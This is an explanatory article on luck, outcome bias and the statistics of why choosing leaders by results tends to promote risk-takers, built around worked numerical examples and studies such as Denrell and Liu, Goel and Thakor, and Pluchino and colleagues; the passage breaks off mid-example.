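# Luck, outcome bias and the promotion of lucky risk-takers to positions of power

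## What does it mean to say that a risk-taker was lucky?

Companies, investors and voters often choose leaders by their results, but some results come from chance rather than ability. Someone who took a large gamble and succeeded can have a better record than an equally able but more careful rival. Statisticians, psychologists and management scholars have studied for decades how often this happens and how well observers notice it.

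Suppose that 1,024 people start with one dollar each and bet all their money on each of ten fair coin tosses. A correct call doubles the money and a wrong call ends the game. About 512 people survive the first toss and about 256 the second. After the tenth, about one person remains, holding $1,024. When a journalist asks how they did it, the winner talks, perhaps sincerely, about staying calm and trusting instinct. Neither made any difference, and many of the losers, whom nobody interviews, were calm too.

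The investor Warren Buffett told a bigger version of the story in an essay that Columbia Business School publishes. If 225 million Americans played, about 220,000 would call correctly ten days in a row. After twenty days, 215 people would still have a perfect record, and each would have turned a dollar into a little over a million. Buffett expected these people to write books about their technique and to ask sceptical professors why, if it can't be done, there are 215 of them. He imagined a business school professor replying that 225 million orangutans would have done about as well.

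### Luck, skill and variance

Luck is the part of a result that the person neither controlled nor could have foreseen, such as how each coin landed. The management scholar Chengwei Liu, speaking to ESMT Berlin, a business school, similarly defined it as a factor "beyond our control or foresight".

To call a risk-taker lucky is to say that the gamble brought in more than it was worth when the person took it. The winner of the coin game chose to stake everything and could see in advance that ruin was likely, so the decision to bet was not luck. But the bet was worth one dollar on average and brought in $1,024, so the luck comes to $1,023. Amstat News' *Winning Isn’t the Only Thing* (2026), a column by the statisticians Mark Otto and MinJae Lee, describes luck in this way, as the residual, which is what remains of a result after subtracting the prediction. The philosopher Nicholas Rescher proposed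 a formula that gives the same figure here. In the version that the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Luck* reports, the amount of luck in an event is its value multiplied by one minus its probability, and $1,024 × (1 − 1/1,024) is $1,023.

Outside a casino, nobody has the right prediction to subtract from the outcome. *The fair reward problem* (Sornette, Wheatley and Cauwels, 2019) treats luck as relative to what an observer can model, so two observers can honestly disagree about it. A founder who sells her company a month before the market collapses looks lucky to a newspaper reader, but less so to a colleague who knows that she had watched the orders fall. Luck is also hard to identify in single events. The philosopher McKinnon, whose account the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes, gives the example of a basketball player who normally makes 90 per cent of free throws. If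 the player does better than that over a series, an observer can attribute the excess to luck but cannot say which shots were lucky. A business career may contain only two or three very big bets, and no one knows the risk-taker's normal success rate.

Skill is the lasting part of a person's performance, the part that would show again in the same situation. A strong chess player who beats a beginner today will very probably do so tomorrow. This definition applies wherever the ability came from. Sornette and colleagues discuss the "birth lottery" of genes, family wealth and upbringing, and in that sense even talent is luck. That matters a good deal for fairness but much less to a board choosing a chief executive, because an inherited talent will still be there next year. Most activities mix skill and luck, and Sornette and colleagues reproduce a scale by the investment writer Michael Mauboussin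 that runs from roulette to chess. An activity's place on it depends on how the spread of actual results compares with the spread that pure chance would produce.

Variance is how widely the possible results of a choice are spread around their average. A cautious player in the coin game who bets only ten cents on each toss also ends with one dollar on average, but with a much lower variance than the bold player. The cautious player can finish with no more than two dollars, while the bold player finishes with either nothing or $1,024. This is how an outsider would describe a choice, though. *Managerial Perspectives on Risk and Risk Taking*, a study of how executives think about risk, concluded that managers do not decide by weighing averages against variances, contrary to classical theory. Someone can take a very high-variance course without thinking of it as a gamble.

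### Three ways to misread a success

Outcome bias is giving a decision's result more weight than it deserves as evidence of how good the decision was. A pure example is praising someone's judgement because they staked everything on a coin toss and won, despite knowing that the coin was fair. Baron and Hershey found the bias in experiments reported in *Outcome bias in decision evaluation* (1988), even among people who agreed that they should ignore the outcome.

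Survivorship bias is drawing conclusions from people who succeeded while those who did the same and failed are out of sight. For example, a reader may learn about mortgaging a house to fund a company only from founders who kept the house. The management scholar Jerker Denrell once heard a speaker say that successful entrepreneurs had persisted through early failures and won support for projects that most people doubted. Denrell thought that a person would also need these traits "in order to fail spectacularly" (Stanford Graduate School of Business, 2004). A founder with a bad idea who lacks persistence gives up early and loses little. Denrell's paper *Vicarious Learning, Undersampling of Failure, and the Myths of Management* argues more generally that the firms anyone can observe have survived a process that removed many others, and that books and the business press leave out still more of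 the failures. If risky firms tend to do either very well or very badly, and the ones that did badly have gone, taking risks will look like a good policy.

Regression to the mean is the tendency of extreme performers to be less extreme the next time, because part of their first result was luck. Someone who correctly calls ten coin tosses out of ten will, on average, get five of the next ten right. Liu and De Rond (2016), in *Good Night, and Good Luck*, describe a mistake people make when they overlook this. A manager praises people after an unusually good month and scolds them after an unusually bad one. Because results tend to get worse after a very good month and better after a very bad one, the manager concludes that scolding works and praise does harm, even though neither may have had any effect.

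### Why a good result still counts for something

In *More Than You Know*, Mauboussin retells a story about a blackjack player who had seventeen and asked for another card. Nine of the thirteen card ranks would have taken him over twenty-one and lost him the hand. The dealer asked if he was sure, turned over a four, and said "Nice hit." Mauboussin uses the story to introduce a table by the decision researchers Jay Russo and Paul Schoemaker, which separates the quality of a decision from the quality of its result. The cell names below are theirs. The example of a drunk driver who gets home safely comes from CFA Institute (2025), the association of investment professionals, and the other three cells complete that example.

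| | Good result | Bad result |
|---|---|---|
| **Good decision** | Deserved success: a sober driver takes you home and you arrive safely | Bad break: a sober driver takes you home and another car hits you |
| **Bad decision** | Dumb luck: you drive home drunk and arrive safely | Poetic justice: you drive home drunk and crash |

Otto and Lee use a nearly identical table and regard dumb luck as the most damaging cell, because the reward arrives before anyone has noticed that the decision was poor. An observer usually sees only the outcome (the column) and has to guess the quality of the decision (the row).

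A good result is some evidence that the decision behind it was good. Suppose that 60 of 100 good decisions succeed, and 40 of 100 bad ones. Somebody who knows only that a decision succeeded should then lean towards thinking it was a good one, but only slightly, because 40 of the 100 successes came from bad decisions. Baron and Hershey explain that the person who decided often knew things that the judge does not, and a good result makes it more likely that those things were favourable. Once the judge knows everything that the decider knew, the result adds nothing, which is why the coin winner's $1,024 is no evidence of judgement. Baron and Hershey add that results are most useful when deciders have a motive to mislead their judges about what they knew. Such motives are not rare in boardrooms, so a board that relies on results is not simply being foolish.

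Researchers have argued over when judging by outcomes is a sensible inference and when it is a bias. Hershey and Baron complained in 1992 that studies of the habit had failed to establish that it was a bias. Lipshitz replied in *Judgment by Outcomes* (1995) that it can be studied whether or not it is one. Copying successful people can also be reasonable, according to *A normative theory of luck* (2023), because the most successful may be both luckier and better than everyone else.

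Buffett told the coin story to argue for skill. If 40 of the 215 winning orangutans came from one zoo in Omaha, he wrote, you would want to know what the zookeeper was feeding them. Buffett's own zoo was a group of investors who had learned from the same teacher, Benjamin Graham, and had beaten the market for years with largely different shares. The different shares matter because a hundred people who copy one caller count as only one case. It also matters that Buffett said he had picked these investors out before most of their success. In the game with 1,024 players, the chance that somebody calls all ten tosses is about 63 per cent, but the chance that a particular person named beforehand does so is less than one in a thousand. Buffett's example calls for some caution because he chose the group and belonged to it, but he is right that success is much better evidence of skill when it was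 predicted than when people notice it only afterwards.

Results are least informative when the danger is a rare disaster. If one plant has a yearly accident risk of one in a hundred and another has a risk of one in a thousand, the first has a 90 per cent chance of getting through ten years without an accident and the second a 99 per cent chance. Ten years without an accident therefore give the owners almost no evidence of which plant they have. March and Levinthal (1993), in *The myopia of learning*, expected people who work in nuclear safety to become overconfident because they so seldom experience the event that would correct them. Liu and De Rond trace the loss of the space shuttle *Columbia* to the practice of counting lucky near-misses as successes.

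### Three claims that can fail separately

The worry about lucky risk-takers in powerful posts combines three claims:

1. Choosing leaders by results favours people who take large risks.
2. The people who do the choosing credit the winners' luck as skill.
3. The winners go on taking large risks in the higher post.

March and Levinthal come close to asserting all of them. They write that finishing first in a large field requires doing things well, doing something different, and being lucky enough for the difference to pay off. In their account, successful people then attribute their success to ability and underestimate the risks they run, and organisations promote successful people. The argument is persuasive, but each step needs its own evidence.

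Choosing by results need not favour risk-takers if the record is long enough. March and Levinthal acknowledge that ability determines the ranking over a very large number of performances. Some evidence does fit the claim that choosing by results favours risk-takers. *Characteristics of Risk Taking Executives*, a study of more than 500 top-level business executives, found that the most successful were the biggest risk-takers. But a sample of top executives leaves out the people who took similar risks and never reached the top, and these executives may have become bolder because they succeeded.

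The people who promote a lucky risk-taker need not be mistaken about luck. The board of a failing company may appoint a known gambler because it wants someone who will gamble, without misjudging the candidate's record.

Someone who took one desperate risk to save a division may become careful after promotion, when there is more to lose. The same study of executives found that the most mature were the most averse to risk. Leaders who keep gambling may do so for different reasons. Risk-tolerant leaders see the spread of possible results correctly and accept it. Overconfident leaders underestimate the spread, and overoptimistic leaders overestimate the average result. Better information might change the behaviour of overconfident and overoptimistic leaders, but risk-tolerant leaders already know the risks they are taking.

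If choosing people by results favours risk-takers, and they keep taking large risks once promoted, risk-takers will be common in high posts even when boards understand luck perfectly. If boards misjudge luck, nobody will try to correct for this.

### Selection and incentive

A contest can select among people according to how they already behave, and it can also give them an incentive to behave differently. Suppose that half the coin players are bold by temperament and half are cautious, and that none of them knows that anyone who finishes with at least $1,000 will get a job. Only a bold player can get the job, through selection alone, because nobody changed a bet to get it. If the players learn about the job before the first toss, the incentive will lead some of the cautious ones to start staking everything, because ten-cent bets can never take them past two dollars.

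Selection and incentive often appear together. *A normative theory of luck* describes a model by James March in which many firms compete to finish first. The winner is likely to be the firm with the most variable performance (selection), and weak firms have a reason to take excessive risks because they could not win otherwise (incentive). Sornette and colleagues are mainly concerned with incentive when they warn that rewarding luck encourages a culture of gambling. But the two can also have opposite effects on risk-taking. Robert Rubin, a former US Treasury secretary whom Mauboussin quotes, said that judging people only by results deters them from risks they ought to take. An organisation that punishes every failure could therefore have a timid staff led by a few people whose gambles happened to succeed.

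The thesis about lucky risk-takers is about selection, so it would hold even if no candidate ever took a risk in order to be promoted.

The question arises for frontier AI companies, which train the most capable general AI models of their time, because a few people there make decisions whose worst results nobody could undo. Judging by outcomes can work well where people can try, fail and try again. But as the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Should We Base Moral Judgments on Intentions or Outcomes?* points out, it is the wrong method where people cannot risk several rounds of trial and error.

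## Are the most successful people the most skilled?

Someone who picks the person with the best results will usually get somebody good, but seldom the best. How good depends on how much luck varies, and a simple model makes the relation exact. Suppose that each person's result is the sum of a skill score and a luck score. Both scores follow a bell curve with an average of zero, and a person's luck has nothing to do with their skill. An observer who sees only the result should then estimate skill like this:

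expected skill = result × skill variance ÷ (skill variance + luck variance)

Variance is the average squared distance from the mean. Its square root, the standard deviation, is roughly the size of a typical deviation.

The formula comes from plotting everyone's skill against their result and drawing the straight line that best predicts skill. The slope of that line is the covariance of skill and result (a measure of how much they rise and fall together) divided by the variance of the result. Because luck is unrelated to skill, the covariance equals the skill variance, and the variance of the result is the skill variance plus the luck variance. If skill and luck both follow bell curves, the line gives the exact expected skill for each result.

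If skill has a variance of 1 and luck has a standard deviation of 1, a person with a result of 4 has an expected skill of 4 × 1/(1 + 1) = 2, so half of the result was probably luck. If luck instead has a standard deviation of 3, its variance is 9, and the person's expected skill is only 4 × 1/(1 + 9) = 0.4. Their expected result on the next attempt is also 0.4, a tenth of the last one. This drop is an example of regression to the mean.

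Longer records are a better guide to skill because luck averages out. *Quantifying luck vs. skill in sports* (2014) applies the same reasoning to teams' win rates, where the variance due to luck is about 0.25 divided by the number of games. If teams' true win rates have a standard deviation of five percentage points, and a team wins 60 per cent of its first 25 games, the best estimate of its true win rate is 52 per cent. If it still has that record after 100 games, the best estimate rises to 55 per cent.

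The fraction in the formula is also the share of the variance in results that skill accounts for. Martin, Hofman and colleagues (2016), in *Exploring limits to prediction in complex social systems*, used this share to measure how predictable success is. They tried to predict how far posts on Twitter would spread, using only information available beforehand about the users, the content and their past success. Their best model explained less than half of the variance. The remainder is an upper limit on luck's share, because it also includes whatever the model missed. Nobody has nearly as much data about executives' careers.

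### The best result and the best person

In the simple model, a higher result always implies higher expected skill, so a board that knows nothing else should still prefer the candidate with the best record, even though that candidate is rarely the most skilled. Lewis (2015), in *Why the tails come apart*, explains this with a scatter plot of two correlated quantities. The points form a rough ellipse, which narrows as the correlation strengthens. Unless the correlation is perfect, the ellipse has rounded ends, so the point furthest to the right (the best result) is usually not the highest point (the greatest skill).

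*Inequalities, chance and success in sport competitions* (Sobkowicz, Frank and colleagues, 2019) describes the economist Robert Frank's simulations of contests in which performance depended mostly on talent and effort, and a little on luck. Only a small minority of the winners were the most talented and hard-working contestants, but Frank insisted that nobody could win without talent and hard work.

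It is easy to show that the top performer is often not the most skilled person, but much harder to show that top performers are less skilled on average than the people just below them. Denrell and Liu draw this distinction for products in *The Outcome-Quality Dip*. It was already well known that a poor product can get lucky and win a large market share. They wanted to know whether an informed observer should expect products with larger shares to be worse on average. This can happen only if something makes very good results less reliable evidence of quality than fairly good ones.

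### Mixing gamblers with cautious people

Differences in how much risk people take can cause this. Suppose half the people are cautious and the other half are gamblers, and the standard deviation of luck is 1 for the cautious and 3 for the gamblers. Skill follows the same bell curve in both groups. The observer sees each person's result but cannot tell who is a gambler.

| Result | Chance that the person is a gambler | Expected skill |
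|---|---|---|
| 1 | 35% | 0.36 |
| 2.5 | 61% | 0.64 |
| 3.5 | 84% | 0.58 |
| 4.5 | 96% | 0.52 |
| 6.4 | more than 99.9% | 0.64 |
| 8 | more than 99.9% | 0.80 |

Someone with a result of 2.5 has an expected skill of 1.25 if cautious and 0.25 if a gambler. There is a 39 per cent chance that they are cautious and a 61 per cent chance that they are a gambler, so the weighted average is 0.64. Someone with a result of 4.5 has an expected skill of 2.25 if cautious, which is excellent, and 0.45 if a gambler. But cautious people almost never achieve that result, so the observer is almost certainly looking at a gambler, and the weighted average is 0.52.

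A better result therefore raises the expected skill of a person whose type the observer knows, but it also makes a person of unknown type more likely to be a gambler, whose results are weak evidence of skill. Between results of about 2.5 and 4.5, the second effect is larger and expected skill falls. Above that range almost everyone is a gambler, so the probability of gambling can hardly increase, and expected skill rises again by a tenth of a point for each extra point of result. It returns to 0.64 only at a result of about 6.4, which only about one person in a hundred reaches.

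The gamblers in this example are no less skilled than the cautious people. The dip appears only because the observer cannot see who took the risks. The example also does not support the idea that people at the very top are always less skilled than those just below them, since a result of 8 implies more skill than any lower result in the table.

### When the top result needs luck

In *Top performers are not the most impressive when extreme performance indicates unreliability* (2012), Denrell and Liu showed that the decline can reach the very top, for the reason given in the title. Oikofuge's blog post *Keuschnigg et al.: The Plateauing of Cognitive Ability Among Top Earners* explains the paper's two models in words.

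In one model, each person goes through many trials, and a success makes the next success more likely, while a failure makes the next failure more likely. Sociologists call this the Matthew effect, after the Gospel verse about giving more to those who already have. Without the effect, the number of successes rises in a straight line with skill. With a strong effect, the people with the most successes are less skilled on average than people with somewhat fewer. An early lucky streak can't add much to the score of extremely skilled people, who win most of their trials anyway, but it can add a lot to the score of moderately skilled people, who are far more numerous. The reverse happens at the bottom, where the people with the most failures are not the least skilled.

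The other model adds random variation to performance instead, and large enough variation has a similar effect.

The reversal Denrell and Liu describe requires an extreme result that skill alone could not produce. If a strong player can win fifty games out of fifty by playing well, fifty wins are a sign of a strong player. But if even the best player would normally win thirty-five, fifty wins suggest that something other than skill contributed, and perhaps that this player's results depend more on luck than other players' do.

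*A normative theory of luck* illustrates the idea with the American music charts. Liu studied 8,297 acts from 1980 to 2008 and found that musicians with a top-20 hit reached only about 40th to 45th place on average with their next single. Musicians who had peaked between 22nd and 30th had the best prospects, so a record label looking for lasting talent would have done better to sign them. The finding fits the theory, but a chart position also reflects fashion and advertising, and the follow-up to a huge hit may sell badly for reasons unrelated to the singer's ability.

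The evidence on earnings is more relevant to leadership. Sweden had compulsory military service for men until 2010, and every conscript took the same test of cognitive ability. Keuschnigg, van de Rijt and Bol (2023) linked the scores of about 49,000 men to their average earnings over eleven years around the age of forty. Across most of the range, men who earned more had higher scores. Above about 600,000 kronor a year (roughly €60,000) the scores levelled off, and they fell slightly among the very highest earners, according to Oikofuge. Keuschnigg and colleagues found no sign that men with extraordinarily high wages were cleverer than men who earned half as much.

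These data from real people show the pattern that Denrell and Liu's models predict. But a conscription test does not measure the skills that matter to a board. The highest earners may have had more drive, creativity or social ability, which the study did not measure. Cognitive ability beyond a certain level may also be of little use in well-paid jobs. The levelling-off is clearer than the final dip, so the safe conclusion is that a very high salary is no stronger evidence of a man's intelligence than a high one.

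### Luck that lasts and luck that starts afresh

The gamblers in the examples differed in how much risk they took. Denrell, Liu and Le Mens (2017), in *When More Selection Is Worse*, removed that difference and still found that long-standing winners could be less skilled than more recent ones.

Denrell and colleagues simulated fifty firms, each with a skill of either 0 or 1, with equal probability. A firm's performance was its skill plus a luck score that it drew once, on entering the market, and kept. In every period, new firms replaced the worst-performing 10 per cent, again with an even chance of high skill. They ran the simulation 10,000 times for each kind of luck.

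When luck followed a bell curve, the share of highly skilled firms rose steadily, as one would expect from the survival of the fittest. When luck followed a heavy-tailed distribution, in which extreme values are far more common, the share rose at first, then fell, and ended close to the 50 per cent at which it had started. (The distribution was a t-distribution with one degree of freedom, a standard and very extreme example.) With this distribution, firms that had survived for 100 periods were less likely to be highly skilled than firms that had survived for 20.

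Suppose, for example, that a firm has a performance of 4 and luck follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. A skilled firm would have needed luck of 3 to get there, and an unskilled one luck of 4. Luck of 3 is about 33 times as likely as luck of 4, so the firm is almost certainly skilled. Now suppose that luck is heavy-tailed and the firm has a performance of 100. A skilled firm would have needed luck of 99 and an unskilled one luck of 100, which are almost equally likely, so the chance that the firm is skilled is about 50.5 per cent. At a more ordinary performance of 2, it would be 71 per cent. Only firms with extreme performance survive for many periods, and skill makes the least difference at that level.

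If firms instead draw new luck in every period, the share of skilled firms rises throughout, even with heavy-tailed luck. Each period is then a separate test that a firm must pass to survive. An unskilled firm may pass one or two by luck but is unlikely to keep doing so, whereas a firm that keeps its first draw for life effectively takes only one test, however old it gets. In the formula at the start of the section, averaging nine results with fresh luck reduces the luck variance from 9 to 1, so an average result of 4 implies a skill of 2 instead of 0.4. Averaging does not reduce the variance if all nine results carry the same luck.

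Most careers lie somewhere between these extremes. Denrell and colleagues also tried a version in which each period added new luck to the old, so performance changed over time but past luck continued to affect it. The share of skilled firms still fell eventually if enough firms left in each period.

An observer can therefore look at how many separate tests a long record contains. A founder whose company has grown for ten years because of one early bet has passed something closer to one test than to ten, while a manager who has turned round four unrelated businesses in different decades has passed more. This is why it matters so much whether founders who succeed once can do it again with a new company.

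It is harder to say how often luck in business is heavy-tailed. Martin and colleagues note that wealth, firm size and scientific citations all have heavy-tailed distributions, but this does not prove that luck does too, because a market could also turn small differences in skill into enormous differences in income.

### Two simulations with different winners

*Talent vs Luck* (Pluchino, Biondo and Rapisarda, 2018) makes the best-known claim that luck matters more than talent. It simulated 1,000 people over a working life of forty years. Talent followed a bell curve with a mean of 0.6 and a standard deviation of 0.1, on a scale from 0 to 1. Everyone started with 10 units of capital, which stood for success in general. The simulation also had 500 events that moved around among the people, half of them lucky and half unlucky. People lost half their capital when they met an unlucky event, and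 when they met a lucky one, the probability that their capital doubled was equal to their talent.

In a typical run, the richest person finished with 2,560 units and had a talent of 0.61, barely above average. The most talented person, at 0.89, finished with less than one unit. The twenty richest people owned 44 per cent of the wealth. Over 100 runs, the largest fortune (40,960 units) went to someone of average talent, and the richest person had a talent above 0.8 in only 3 per cent of the runs. Pluchino and colleagues conclude that luck matters more than talent for achieving great success.

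The 3 per cent of wins that went to people with a talent above 0.8 is slightly more than their share, because the model's bell curve puts only about 2.3 per cent of the population above that level. In a larger set of 10,000 runs, the winners' talents followed a bell curve with a mean of 0.667 and a standard deviation of 0.09, which puts about 7 per cent of the winners above 0.8, or three times their share of the population. The same figures imply that a person with a talent of 0.8 was about three times as likely to finish first as a person with a talent of 0.6. Most winners had middling talent because most people did. Pluchino and colleagues accept this point when they discuss individuals, and add that the most talented person in each run ended with 63 units on average, against 33 for people of average talent.

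The model also gives talent a very small role. People met an average of 1.35 lucky events and 1.66 unlucky ones in forty years, and about 16 per cent met neither. Talent mattered only when a lucky event occurred, which for most people happened at most twice. It didn't prevent or soften misfortunes, or help anyone find more opportunities. Pluchino and colleagues count risk-taking as part of talent, along with intelligence and hard work, so the simulation cannot show whether bold people do better than cautious ones.

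All three later worked with Sobkowicz and Frank to simulate sports contests, which produced quite different winners. A million competitors entered a knockout tournament in groups of ten, and only the best performer in each group advanced, leaving one champion after six rounds. Performance was a weighted average of a competitor's fixed talent and a luck score drawn again each round. The researchers ran each version of the tournament 1,000 times.

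Even when luck counted for half of the performance, practically everyone who won the fifth round had a talent above 0.8 on a scale from 0 to 1, where the average was 0.5. But almost all of these winners had also had better-than-average luck in nearly every round, and most had been in the luckiest quarter in more than half of the rounds. Some of the people they beat near the end were even more talented.

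The models disagree because several of their assumptions differ. In the tournament, luck from one round doesn't carry over to the next, while in *Talent vs Luck* each doubling stays in a person's capital and later doublings build on it. Luck in the tournament can also add only so much to a score. When luck counts for half, someone with a talent of 0.5 can never score above 0.75, and someone with a talent of 0.9 passes that score whenever their luck is above 0.6. The tournament also tests talent in every round, rather than only when a chance event occurs.

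The result also depends on how many entrants are very talented. The tournament had a million entrants, and in the version above talent had a standard deviation of 0.2, which put about 16,750 of them above 0.9. With a standard deviation of 0.1, only about 31 were above 0.9, and the later rounds produced very talented winners only if luck counted for less. The simulations describe different kinds of career, so they do not contradict each other, but neither can show which kind a chief executive has had.

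Sobkowicz and colleagues compared their tournament with Olympic 100-metre races since 1968 and found that luck made a small but real contribution, even though officials work hard to keep chance out of these races. A small contribution can be enough to decide the result when the top competitors are closely matched. In the 2016 final, Usain Bolt finished 0.12 seconds, or about one per cent, ahead of the runner in fourth place.

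A contest that is very good at finding skill can therefore leave the final choice to luck, because it removes everyone who is clearly worse. *A normative theory of luck* describes a 1977 study by James March and a co-author of the careers of school superintendents in Wisconsin. The superintendents had already come through several rounds of selection, and their chances of moving up or losing the job were all much the same. March and his co-author called these careers "almost random". The superintendents may all have been good at their jobs, but in ways that the school boards could no longer tell apart.

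### Replaying the same market

A simulation contains only the luck that its makers put in. Real markets are harder to study because history happens only once. The economist Sherwin Rosen argued that small differences in talent can lead to very large differences in earnings. The sociologist Robert Merton stressed outside circumstances and resources, which can lift a less talented person above a more talented one. Either account could explain why one singer earns a thousand times as much as another, and their incomes alone cannot show which explanation is correct.

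In 2006, Matthew Salganik, Peter Dodds and Duncan Watts ran the same market several times. More than 14,000 people visited a website where they could listen to 48 songs by unknown bands and download the ones they liked. Some visitors saw only the names of the bands and songs, and the experimenters used their downloads as a measure of each song's quality. They randomly assigned the other visitors to one of eight separate "worlds", where they could also see how often earlier visitors to the same world had downloaded each song. Every world began with the same songs and no downloads. Dodds's lecture slides, *Voting, Success, and Superstars* (2010), cover the experiment together with Rosen's theory.

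The worlds ended up with different hits, so quality alone did not decide which songs succeeded. "Lockdown" by the band 52metro ranked 26th out of 48 songs in quality, but finished first in one world and 40th in another. A song among the five best had only about an even chance of becoming one of the five most popular. When the website made other people's choices more prominent, the gap between hits and failures grew, and hits became harder to predict.

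Only who happened to arrive, and what the first few chose, can explain such differences between worlds. The experiment is direct evidence that a market can turn early luck into large and lasting success. Pluchino and colleagues say it found no correlation between success and quality, which is too strong, because the best songs rarely did badly and the worst rarely did well. Luck mattered most for the many songs in between that were good enough to succeed.

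People's careers could work the same way, since employers and investors also look at what others have already chosen. Unlike songs, though, people can improve because of their early success. A manager promoted early by luck may get better training, more capable colleagues and harder problems to practise on, and may really be more skilled ten years later.

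## Why does choosing leaders by results favour risk-takers?

Suppose a company has 100 managers whose yearly results each follow a bell curve with an average of zero. Ninety are cautious, and their results have a standard deviation of 1. Ten are bold, and their results have a standard deviation of 3. The board wants a new chief executive and considers everyone with a result above 3.

For a cautious manager, a result above +3 is more than three standard deviations above average and has a probability of 0.135 per cent. For a bold manager, it is only more than one standard deviation above average, and the probability is 15.9 per cent. The board can therefore expect 90 × 0.00135 = 0.12 cautious managers and 10 × 0.159 = 1.59 bold ones above +3. Bold managers make up 93 per cent of that expected total, although they are only a tenth of the company's managers. Because the bell curve is symmetrical,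 they also make up 93 per cent of the people below −3, but the board has no reason to look at that group.

Boldness can look good to the board even when it lowers average results. Suppose the bold managers' average is half a point lower than everyone else's. To score above 3, they now have to beat their own average by 3.5 points, or 1.17 standard deviations, and the probability of doing so falls to 12.2 per cent. The board can still expect 1.22 bold managers to score above 3, compared with 0.12 cautious ones, so 91 per cent of the candidates are bold.

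The advantage depends on how high the board sets the bar. With equal averages, the expected numbers are:

| Result above | Cautious managers | Bold managers | Share who are bold |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 75.7 | 6.3 | 8% |
| 0 | 45 | 5 | 10% |
| 1 | 14.3 | 3.7 | 21% |
| 2 | 2.0 | 2.5 | 55% |
| 3 | 0.12 | 1.59 | 93% |
| 4 | 0.003 | 0.91 | 99.7% |

Choosing leaders by results favours risk-takers when there are few places to fill, as with the single post of chief executive. A company that promotes all but its few worst performers favours the cautious.

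Judging managers on a longer record helps only to a limited extent. Averaging nine independent years of results divides every standard deviation by three. If the bar is lowered from 3 to 1, a cautious manager is as likely to reach it as in a single year. Even when the bold managers' average is half a point below the cautious managers', they make up 85 per cent of those above the bar. After a hundred years, with the bar at 0.3, their share would be 24 per cent, but careers are much shorter than that.

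### The number of rivals

The same effect drives James March's (1991) model of firms competing to finish first, which compares one competitor with a group of identical rivals. March gave promotion within an organisation as one example of such a contest. Against a single rival, only the average matters. The bold manager with the lower average beats one cautious manager 44 per cent of the time, but finishes first against 99 cautious managers about 16 per cent of the time, compared with an equal share of 1 per cent.

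The winner has to beat the best of the rivals. A single rival is as likely to do badly as to do well, but the best of 99 has almost certainly done very well. A competitor whose results vary widely has more chance of scoring far above their own average, but also more chance of finishing last. To someone who only cares about coming first, finishing last is no worse than finishing fiftieth. March found that variance matters more as the number of rivals grows, and that in the limit the average becomes irrelevant.

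Learning usually makes a manager's work more reliable as well as better on average. If the work is more reliable only because there are fewer bad results, the manager's chance of coming first doesn't fall. But if learning also removes the occasional brilliant result, the manager can become better at the job and less likely to get promoted.

### Goel and Thakor's contest for the top job

In *Overconfidence, CEO Selection, and Corporate Governance*, the finance scholars Anand Goel and Anjan Thakor (2008) modelled this effect in how companies choose chief executives. More than two managers compete for the post. Nobody knows how able any of them is, and each chooses how risky a project to run. The board sees how each project turned out but not how much risk the manager took, and it promotes the manager it judges most able.

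If all *n* managers took the same risk, each would have a one in *n* chance of winning promotion. A manager who takes more risk than the others has a better chance, for the reason March gave: with at least two rivals, the best rival's result is usually above average. This gives every manager some reason to take more risk, but managers are also risk-averse, so each stops when a better chance of promotion no longer seems worth the danger. Overconfident managers underestimate how widely their results may vary, so they go past that point without noticing. They may sincerely think they are careful, but they end up with the riskiest projects and more than their share of promotions.

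Goel and Thakor found that promoting the manager with the best payoff can still be the board's best choice for shareholders, even though this favours risk-takers. In their example, the board's estimate of a manager's ability depends on the payoff and not on the risk taken to get it, so the manager with the best payoff is the best choice.

In a simple example, ten managers compete to become chief executive, and half of all managers are able. Nine run routine projects that turn out the same whoever is in charge. The tenth takes on a difficult project, at which able managers succeed 60 per cent of the time and less able managers 40 per cent, so it has a 50 per cent chance of success overall. If it succeeds, there is a 60 per cent chance that the tenth manager is able, compared with 50 per cent for each of the others, and the board should promote the tenth manager. If it fails, the chance is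 only 40 per cent, and the board should choose one of the other nine. The risk-taker therefore gets the job half the time, rather than the one time in ten expected from a random choice. This rule gives the board an able chief executive 55 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent if it refused to promote risk-takers.

The board in this example accounts for luck correctly. It still promotes the bold manager five times as often as a random draw with equal chances would, because only that manager's project gave the board any information.

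### Risk that reveals ability and risk that hides it

If able and less able managers in the same example both succeeded at the difficult project half the time, the bold manager would still have the best result half the time, and a board that goes by results would still promote them. But their success would no longer be evidence of ability, so the company would gain nothing from promoting by results.

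The harm is greater when the cautious managers' results contain real information that the gambler's results obscure. The computer scientists Emelianov, Gast and colleagues studied this problem for hiring and college admissions in *On Fair Selection in the Presence of Implicit Variance* (2020). In their model, two groups have the same spread of true quality, but the chooser's estimates are noisier for one group. Someone who picks the highest estimates takes too many people from the noisier group whenever there are places for fewer than half of the candidates. Emelianov and colleagues proved that taking the same proportion from each group always raises the average quality of the people chosen.

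Choosing separately from cautious people and gamblers can greatly raise the average skill of those chosen. In the earlier example, half the population is cautious and half gambles, and the gamblers' luck has three times the spread. If a company chooses the top tenth by results, about 90 per cent of those chosen are gamblers, and their average skill is 0.59. If it takes the top tenth of each group, average skill rises to 0.90. If the company knew who had gambled, it could apply the skill formula to each person's result, which would raise average skill to 1.00 and give about 90 per cent of the places to the cautious.

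Whether a bold winner deserves the job therefore depends on whether able people win that kind of bet more often than less able people do. *Incentive Design for Talent Discovery* (Madsen, Williams and Skrzypacz, 2022) models jobs where employees decide for themselves how to spend their time, such as those in management, software engineering and research. In the model, a routine task gives the same result whoever does it, while an experimental task succeeds more often for talented people. An engineer who gets a difficult new design to work has probably shown talent that ten years of maintaining the old one would not reveal.

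An oil executive who leaves the company exposed to the oil price and does well when it rises has shown much less skill. The same is true of a fund manager who puts clients' money into one volatile currency, unless they can predict currencies better than other people. Yet investors choose fund managers by results. Hvide and Kristiansen (2000) cite evidence in *Risk Taking in Selection Contests* that the funds with the highest returns in one year attract most of the new money in the following years.

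Many senior jobs mix the two kinds of risk. When a chief executive buys a rival company, the outcome depends partly on how well they combine the two businesses and partly on how interest rates change. Goel and Thakor's finding is a good defence of promoting stars only where skill accounts for much of their results.

### When the candidates know the rule

Besides selecting among managers, the contest can give cautious ones an incentive to gamble, and it can then become worse at identifying able people.

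Hvide and Kristiansen show how this happens in a model with two types of contestant, able and less able. Suppose the types are equally common. If everyone plays safe, an able contestant always beats a less able one. Anyone can instead gamble. A successful gamble beats every safe result, and a failed one comes last. Gambles succeed 20 per cent of the time for the less able and 40 per cent for the able.

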